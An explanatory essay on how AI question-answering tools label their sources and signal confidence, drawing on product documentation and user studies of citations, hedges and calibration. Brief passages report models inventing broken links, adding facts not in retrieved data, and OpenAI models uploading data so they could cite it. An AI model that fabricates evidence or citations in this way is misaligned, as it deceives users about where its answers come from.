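Snowflake gives two accounts of how its approved queries are used. According to the Cortex Analyst documentation, the tool uses a similar approved query to generate the SQL for its response. According to *Behind the Build*, Snowflake's account of the assistant it built for its own salespeople, the assistant uses a query that the data team has already tested instead of composing a new one. That assistant shows a shield with the words "This response is based on a verified query", which could describe either case. If the tool generated the SQL, the person who approved the original query may never have seen the version that ran. Changing California to Texas in a query is harmless, but a small change to the dates could alter the answer.

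A designer can at least set this label in code. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* describes a field, returned with the SQL, that contains the approved query the tool used, or null if it used none. The field also includes the question that the approved query answers, which a program can show to the user. Snowflake puts this information under the name "confidence", although a query's name and question don't show how likely the answer is to be right.

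Power BI is Microsoft's software for business reports, and its Copilot assistant answers questions about them. Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI* explains that a report's author can approve a chart and attach phrases that should bring it up. A chart saved under "Snowboard sales by month" would also appear if someone asked for "Snowboard sales for November". The reply has a checkmark and shows the phrase it matched, so the user can see how Copilot understood the question.

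The matched phrase leaves out the filters, though. If the author saved the chart while it was showing only the Northwest region, Power BI saves that filter too, and users can't override it. Someone who asks for snowboard sales by month then gets only the Northwest's sales, with a checkmark and a matched phrase that both look right. The filter appears only in a separate section headed "How Copilot arrived at this".

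The checkmark also appears on a reply that includes an AI-written summary. The author approved the chart, but presumably not the sentences that a model later writes about it. Approved charts can also become outdated, because changes to the chart in the report do not reach the approved copy. A team could correct an error in the report but leave it in the approved copy.

In all three products, an answer based on a wrong or outdated record can still carry a badge, because the approval covers the query or the chart, not the data.

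### A true label on a wrong answer

Software can set the source label based on the route a question took, as in WikiSP. If the model writes the label instead, it can write "according to the database" even when it did not use one. The retrieval status line is a compromise between these two methods.

A label based on whether the program used the database or the model can still mislead if a model rewrites the database result. In FactFinder's tests, 11% of the replies that a model wrote from graph results contained added facts. A "From the database" label above such a reply would also cover facts that the database never returned. To avoid this, the program can insert the returned value directly into the reply and label only that value.

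An accurate label can accompany a wrong answer. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studied systems that retrieve part of a knowledge graph and let a language model choose the answer from it. In the main experiment, software forced Llama 4 Scout either to pick items from the retrieved part or to reply that it didn't know. Every item it returned could therefore have carried the label "From the knowledge graph". The researchers marked an item as wrong if it wasn't among the test's reference answers.

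| Test | Returned items that were wrong | Answered questions with exactly the right items |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 49% | 42.8% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 72% | 51.1% |
| PUGG, questions in Polish | 72% | 45.3% |

The two columns look inconsistent because the model sometimes returned a long list of wrong items for a single question. The second column is closer to a user's experience, and its results are still poor. Restricting the model to items in the graph doesn't stop it from answering "Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?", because Sydney is also an item in the graph.

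These figures are an inexact measure of whether the graph supports an answer. Some references may omit a valid answer, and sometimes the part of the graph that the model received didn't contain the right item, in which case the model should have abstained.

KG-Guard is a small program that estimates the probability that each returned item is wrong. It adds the question to the graph as an extra point connected to the things the question mentions, then examines how each returned item connects to them. It learns from earlier answers marked right or wrong by people or by comparison with test references. It doesn't call a language model, so it takes little compute to run.

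Sawczyn and colleagues report F1 scores of 82.0, 87.4 and 84.3 for detecting wrong items on the three tests. The last two are less impressive than they look, because 72% of the items in those tests were wrong and a program that flagged everything would score 83.5. The program's ranking of the items is better evidence. It scored 94.2 on ComplexWebQuestions and 90.0 on PUGG, on a measure where a random ranking would score about 72. When the researchers sent the flagged items back to the language model for another try, the share of questions with exactly the right items rose by 17 to 18 percentage points on every test.

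A designer could use such a detector to remove the label from doubtful items or to have the system abstain. The detector needs training for each combination of model and retrieval method, so it is more practical for an established system than for one that changes every month.

The researchers also had the answering model summarise its reasoning and list the graph facts it had relied on. Giving this account to a language model judging the answers did not consistently help. When Llama 4 Scout judged its own answers, the account raised F1 from 36.7 to 41.0 on WebQuestionsSP but lowered it from 68.8 to 60.8 on PUGG. A model's list of its own evidence therefore seems a weak basis for a source label. Code could confirm that each listed fact exists in the graph, but not that it answers the question.

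### When the model writes the link

AI search engines cite their sources with links, and a model that writes a link itself can get it wrong. In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested eight AI search engines with excerpts from 200 news articles. The researchers asked each one for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

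Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered.

Grok 3 cited an address that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 replies, often even when it had identified the right article. The model probably composed these addresses itself instead of copying them from search results. Software that attaches the address of a page it has just retrieved can't make that mistake.

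A broken link alerts the user to a problem, but a working link to the wrong article can easily go unnoticed. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times. Even a link that works and matches the answer isn't proof, because OpenAI found that its models had uploaded data so that they could cite it.

The Tow Center ran each query once, and companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the task was harder than it would be for a company searching its own records. Blocked tools could still have declined to answer, but most rarely did.

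### Citations, trust and checking

A label can affect how much people trust an answer even if the label is irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages that the software had found for somebody else's questions.

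Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. GPT-4 wrote each answer before the software searched Google for related pages, so a "Source" label would have been false even for the citations that the experiment counted as valid.

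The 197 participants who saw citations checked them for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%, and only 83 participants checked any at all. These figures overstate how much they checked, because the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its address, even if the participant never opened the page. Random citations no longer raised trust when participants checked them. Average trust was then 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

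Answers that people checked got lower ratings overall, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Participants chose which citations to check, and they may have checked the answers they already doubted. They also chose their own questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. Someone with money or health at stake would probably check more often.

The checking rate matters a great deal for fallback. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, a labelled guess from WikiSP was worth 0.15 if the user checked it and −0.75 if not. At a checking rate of 10%, the average is

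0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × (−0.75) = −0.66

About five in six users would have to check the guess for it to be worth showing. The word "guess" may prompt more checking than a citation does, since a citation suggests that somebody has already checked the answer. Ding and colleagues did not test such wording. A designer can measure how often users check by recording how often they open the record or the second source, and should stop showing high-stakes guesses if few users do.

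### Answers without a label

Labelling only the guesses may also change how people read the unlabelled answers. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines, but people found the unmarked false headlines more believable than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. They apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline had passed a check. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared.

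These experiments used news headlines, so applying them to database answers is an inference, but a reasonable one because the user faces the same ambiguity. An answer without the word "guess" could be a database result that fits the question, or one with a problem that the trigger didn't detect.

WikiSP's figures show how much this could matter. Its parser failed on 24.4% of the development questions. Suppose that half of those failures return a wrong value and the trigger misses them. The unlabelled answers then consist of 75.6 right ones and 12.2 wrong ones for every 100 questions, so the share that is wrong is

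12.2 / (75.6 + 12.2) = 13.9%

GPT-3's labelled guesses were wrong 15.2% of the time. Unlabelled database answers would be almost equally likely to be wrong, although users would see a warning only on the guesses. The guesses would still be incomplete more often, and a better trigger for falling back to GPT-3 would widen the gap between the two. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that unlabelled answers are much safer without measuring them.

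Databricks and Snowflake instead put badges on approved answers. This avoids implying that every other answer has passed a check, but users have to notice when a badge is missing. Snowflake says the shield badge in its sales assistant helps salespeople tell experimental output from dependable answers, which works if they know about the shield and look for it.

Labelling every answer removes the ambiguity. For Snowflake's sample question, the labels might read:

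| Where the answer came from | Label |
|---|---|
| An approved query | "Profit from California last month, from the sales table. Jane Doe approved this query in April 2024." |
| A new query | "Profit from California last month, from the sales table. AI wrote this query and nobody has reviewed it." |
| The model's memory | "This is the AI's guess. The database lookup gave no answer." |

Products leave out the second label more often than any other. It is also the most important label if most questions have no approved query, which is likely wherever people can ask anything.

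### General disclaimers

Many products instead use one general notice for all answers. For example, when Google's Gemini declined some of the Tow Center's questions about politics, it added "I can make mistakes sometimes." Databricks advises Genie's users to check the accuracy of responses because the tool can produce errors and hallucinations. These notices apply equally to every answer, so they don't help users decide which ones to check.

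If the trigger catches every failure, WikiSP gives 37 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, all of them among its 244 guesses. A user who checks only the labelled guesses misses none of these errors and finds one in about every seven checks, compared with one in every 27 for a user who follows a general disclaimer and checks every answer.

If the trigger misses half of the failures, about 141 answers are wrong, and 122 of them have no "guess" label. A user who checks only the guesses misses 87% of the errors. It makes sense to keep a general disclaimer because it covers failures the system doesn't detect, which labels based on the route can't do. But the disclaimer should name the actual risk. "This figure comes from your sales table, but the query may not match your question" is more useful than a reminder that AI makes mistakes, because it tells the user what to check.

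## Signals of how sure the system is

WikiSP puts "GPT-3 guesses that" in front of every fallback answer, although some of those guesses are much more likely to be right than others. A *confidence signal* is a word, number or colour that shows how likely a particular answer is to be right. The system has to estimate that likelihood and then show it in a form that people read correctly. Neither step works very well yet, because even good estimation methods give some wrong answers high scores, and people disagree about what a figure such as "85% confident" means.

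### Where the estimate comes from

Suppose a lookup finds no publisher for the novel *Writers & Lovers* and the model answers "Grove Press". The estimate of the model's confidence that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model computed for its tokens as it wrote. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) includes a simple version of this method, which averages the probabilities of the tokens in a response. If the model gave "Grove" a probability of 0.8 and "Press" 0.9, the score would be 0.85. However, the score also depends on the wording. A model that was sure of the publisher might have been just as likely to begin with "The" as with "Grove", which would lower the probability of "Grove".

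The system can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, a method called *self-consistency*. Models choose their words partly at random, so an unsure model tends to give varying answers. If seven out of ten further answers name Grove Press, the score is 0.7. The software has to recognise different wordings of the same answer, and for factual questions *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* uses another language model to do this. Ten extra answers take roughly ten times as much computing as one.

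A third option is to ask the model how sure it is. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) repeats the question and the proposed answer, then asks for a score from 0, for completely unsure, to 100, for absolutely certain. In a variant called *P(True)*, the system asks the model whether the answer is true or false and compares the probabilities of the two words:

P(True) = *p*(True) / (*p*(True) + *p*(False))

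If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Finally, a separately trained program can score the answer, as KG-Guard does for answers chosen from a knowledge graph. The choice of method depends partly on the model provider, because some APIs don't return token probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate is *calibrated* if it matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. Of all the answers with a score of 80%, for example, 80% should be right. Suppose a fallback model gives 100 answers with only two different scores:

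| Score | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to the larger groups:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06

Even with an ECE of 0.06, the overconfident group can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right one does good. At the system's stated confidence of 0.9, each answer in that group has an expected value of 0.9 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.3. At the actual accuracy of 0.8, the value is 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.4, so the system should have abstained.

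A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. In the example above, 72 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that gave every answer a score of 72% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call this separation *discrimination* and measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The scores in the example have an AUROC of 0.62.

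Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers with a score of 90% are right 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead. Relabelling the scores can't fix poor discrimination, because the wrong answers with high scores would still be mixed in with the right ones.

### How well the estimates work

Two studies from 2026 compare the methods on tasks similar to those of a database-first system. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7–8 billion parameters on factual questions that they had to answer from memory, as a fallback model would. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) used questions about tables. The figures are AUROC scores.

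| Method | Factual questions from memory | Questions about tables |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at the first token of the answer | 0.82 | – |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.74–0.75 |
| P(True) | – | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The score in the first row is promising for a fallback model because it comes from a single answer and still did slightly better than ten extra samples. On tables, the model's judgement of its own answer was almost useless. Asking the model the same question again worked much better, as did asking it once with each of four formats of the same table.

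Stated confidence sometimes works better than other signals. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), where models marked students' answers, the confidence scores stated by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average calibration error (ECE 0.100). In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the ranking depended on the measure. On 50 hard science questions, agreement between samples correlated most strongly with being right, but stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer. With so few questions, either result could be due to chance. A designer would do better to test two or three methods on the system's own failed lookups than to rely on a paper's ranking.

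A second pass can also help some models more than others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two measures of confidence on multiple-choice science questions: the likelihood of the model's answer and the same model's later check of that answer. Using the check reduced ECE from 0.134 to 0.064 for Phi-2, a small model, but only from 0.383 to 0.339 for a small DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's confidence scores were still far too inaccurate to show to anyone as percentages.

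Scores also tend to bunch near the top. In the grading study, 86% of the stated and token-based scores were above 0.8, and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. When the researchers drew five samples, all five agreed in 89.5% of cases. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore let most answers through, whether or not they were correct.

Training can improve the scores, but they remain less reliable on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training reduced the ECE of a method based on agreement from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in the training set. On other questions, ECE fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, still slightly worse than the untrained model's result on familiar questions. Failed lookups are likely to include many unfamiliar questions.

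*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The paper illustrates the consequence with a model that would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep fewer than 375 of the 750 right ones and about 20 of the 250 wrong ones. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to answer, discarding the rest is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

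### Errors that repetition can't reveal

Repeated answers, like repeated drafts of a query, can agree and still be wrong. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, offers some examples. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. A model that learned an old benefit rate may repeat it ten times out of ten and score perfectly for agreement.

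Full Fact also found chatbots that gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A confidence percentage would be a poor warning here, because the answer is right for some users and wrong for others, and the percentage doesn't show which. Users need a condition such as "in England".

Asking several models doesn't remove the problem. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and most of them wrongly described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft cabin window as real. Models that learn from similar text or rely on similar clues can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

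### Doubting an answer without having a better one

A signal can change what people believe, whether they check the answer, and what they decide. According to Analysis Group (2026), the consultancy where O'Laughlin works, O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey distinguish these effects as scepticism, verification and reliance in a review in *Current Opinion in Psychology*, and argue that researchers often confuse them. The distinction helps explain why user studies seem to give conflicting results about whether confidence signals work.

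Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured scepticism most directly, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models, all old by now, with the models' explanations. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities or calculated with the P(True) method. The table gives AUROC for people who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

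| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' scores helped identify doubtful answers, but readers received very little of that information. People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the scores probably look more useful here than they would on ordinary questions, where most scores are high.

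In a second experiment, the researchers began the explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and wrote each kind in three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer and when it was longer, although the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A fallback system should therefore keep the explanations for its guesses short.

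Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the responses where it already did. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer, even when its wording gave them reason to doubt it. In 82% of cases they gave the same answer as the model. When they chose a different answer, it was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

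### "I'm not sure, but…"

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge.

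| Group | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nearly nine percentage points, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The hedges reduced the harm from wrong answers, but people who saw no AI answers still did better on the questions the AI got wrong, and they spent less time on the full set of questions. The AI in this experiment was no more accurate than chance, though, so these results don't show that people would do better without an accurate one.

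The first-person hedges also raised the share of people who reported searching the internet themselves from 23% to 34%, and lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness hardly changed, but average willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

Microsoft cites this experiment in its design advice and recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I am 60% confident that…". Kim and colleagues didn't test percentages, so their results don't support the second phrase. Microsoft also sensibly warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

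Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductions:

| Introduction to the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
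| "I know it's" | 100% |

The published figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase, so the percentages are rough. Even so, "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" had very different effects, though they sound nearly the same. If a language model generates its own hedges, users may respond to differences in wording that are unrelated to the model's confidence. It is safer for software to choose from a few fixed phrases based on the score.

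### Red and green numbers

Colour can mark the exact part of an answer that needs checking. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using the ratio of cargo space to length. In their first experiment, with 90 people, a search tool based on GPT-3.5 halved the time each choice took. But the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for the Toyota 4Runner because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. In the comparison that included this car, 47% of the people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine.

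The second experiment gave 120 people a similar tool. One group saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw green for numbers above 50%. The researchers had to use an older model, GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 didn't reveal its token probabilities.

| What people saw | Correct choice, difficult comparison | Rating of the tool's reliability (1–5) |
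|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

The colours worked because they led people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began the difficult task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without. In an easier task, fewer people with colours asked an unnecessary follow-up (5 of 24), which shows that they responded to the warnings selectively.

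These results are close to the best a colour signal could achieve. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task, so the red numbers were usually wrong and asking again usually gave the right answer. In a real fallback system, the second answer would come from the same memory as the first and could repeat the mistake. A red highlight should therefore direct users to a different source. A 50% threshold is also low for green, since a number with a 51% probability would get the same colour as one with 99%.

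The colours doubled the share of correct decisions but barely changed the ratings of reliability, and none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. A satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the improvement in decisions.

### Eight interviews, a survey and an experiment

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), covers several kinds of signal. The researchers first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with signals such as "high" and "low" labels and percentages.

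All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant:

- the chance that the answer was right
- the share of the answer that was accurate
- how much of the answer came from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot had already checked its answer

Several people switched between these meanings within one interview. The last is the most dangerous, because somebody who believes that the system has checked the answer has no reason to check it themselves. A plain sentence about past results would be less confusing. For WikiSP, it might be "About 62% of guesses like this one have been fully right." The designer would also have to measure the accuracy before displaying a number.

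Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but some found them vague without an explanation of how the system calculated them. Interviewees also worried much more about confident errors than about needless doubt. One said they would "probably not use AI again" after a wrong answer with a high score.

The researchers next surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Nearly 95% reported checking answers some of the time. They most often searched online, read the chatbot's sources or looked for what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. People considered it most important to know about an AI's doubts on health (79%), legal matters (77%) and money (72%), and much less so for role-playing and games (42%). These self-reports probably overstate how much people check, since few participants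 in the experiment by Ding and colleagues opened or even looked at the citations.

The experiment involved 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer could be right or wrong. In the wrong version, for example, the chatbot recommended watering the plant every day, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had one of six designs:

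- no signal
- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

People rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

Before people learned whether the answers were right, the signals had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. They trusted the chatbot slightly more with a small label or source icons than with a percentage, though most interviewees had asked for the reverse. But the study used as many wrong answers as right ones, so lower trust isn't a fault. People rated right answers only 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, which suggests that most couldn't tell the difference.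 They trusted the medical answers least, whichever signal they saw.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a system by its accuracy.

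That conclusion is reasonable for a system that people use long enough to discover its mistakes, but it applies much less to a single decision. A patient reading about a dose doesn't see the correct answer on a second screen before taking the pill, so the patient acts on the first impression. The experiment also paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers equally often, so the signals carried no information about correctness. It can show how people react to a signal, but not whether an accurate one would help them. Participants also didn't have to make a decision based on the answer, which Warren and colleagues acknowledge may have made the effects smaller.

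### What warnings cost

People may stop noticing warnings that are usually false alarms, and a better model makes this more likely. Suppose that a system warns about 70% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, which is about what a score with an AUROC of 0.8 could achieve. Of the answers that Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon gave in AA-Omniscience, about 24% and 7% were wrong. If the score worked equally well for both, 1,000 answers from each would produce these warnings:

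| | Wrong answers | Warnings on wrong answers | Warnings on right answers | False alarms, share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 240 | 168 | 190 | 53% |
| Carbon | 70 | 49 | 233 | 83% |

A user of Carbon would have to check nearly six warnings to find one error, and might soon stop checking. The experiments here were too short to measure this. People saw eight questions in Kim's, three comparisons in Spatharioti's second and a single screenshot in Warren's. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error. A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but more errors will then pass without one.

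Warnings also lead people to reject correct answers. Among participants who saw first-person hedges, a hedge was associated with accuracy 8.4 percentage points higher on questions the AI got wrong, but three or four points lower on questions it got right. If those effects held elsewhere, hedging every answer would improve decisions only while the AI was right less than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which led people to reject more correct answers, the limit would be about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis and treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally harmful. But they suggest that hedging every answer could make decisions worse with a model as accurate as Carbon, whereas hedging mainly the doubtful ones could still help.

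A high-confidence signal has the opposite fault, because it makes the remaining errors more persuasive. If the system in the example above marked every answer without a warning in green, 72 of Fable 5.1's wrong answers would be green, about 11% of all green answers. Warren and colleagues found no sign that a high-confidence signal raised belief in right answers more than in wrong ones, so we can't expect people to spot those errors. When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if they had seen a high-confidence signal than a low one, though this may be partly because they had trusted the answer more to begin with. For high-stakes questions, it is probably best to use green only for scores at which testing has shown answers to be nearly always right, or not to use it at all.

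Companies that choose these signals also have to consider whether people will keep using the product. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge that improved decisions most was also the one that made people less willing to use the system. A company that compared designs by repeat visits instead of correct decisions could easily remove that hedge.
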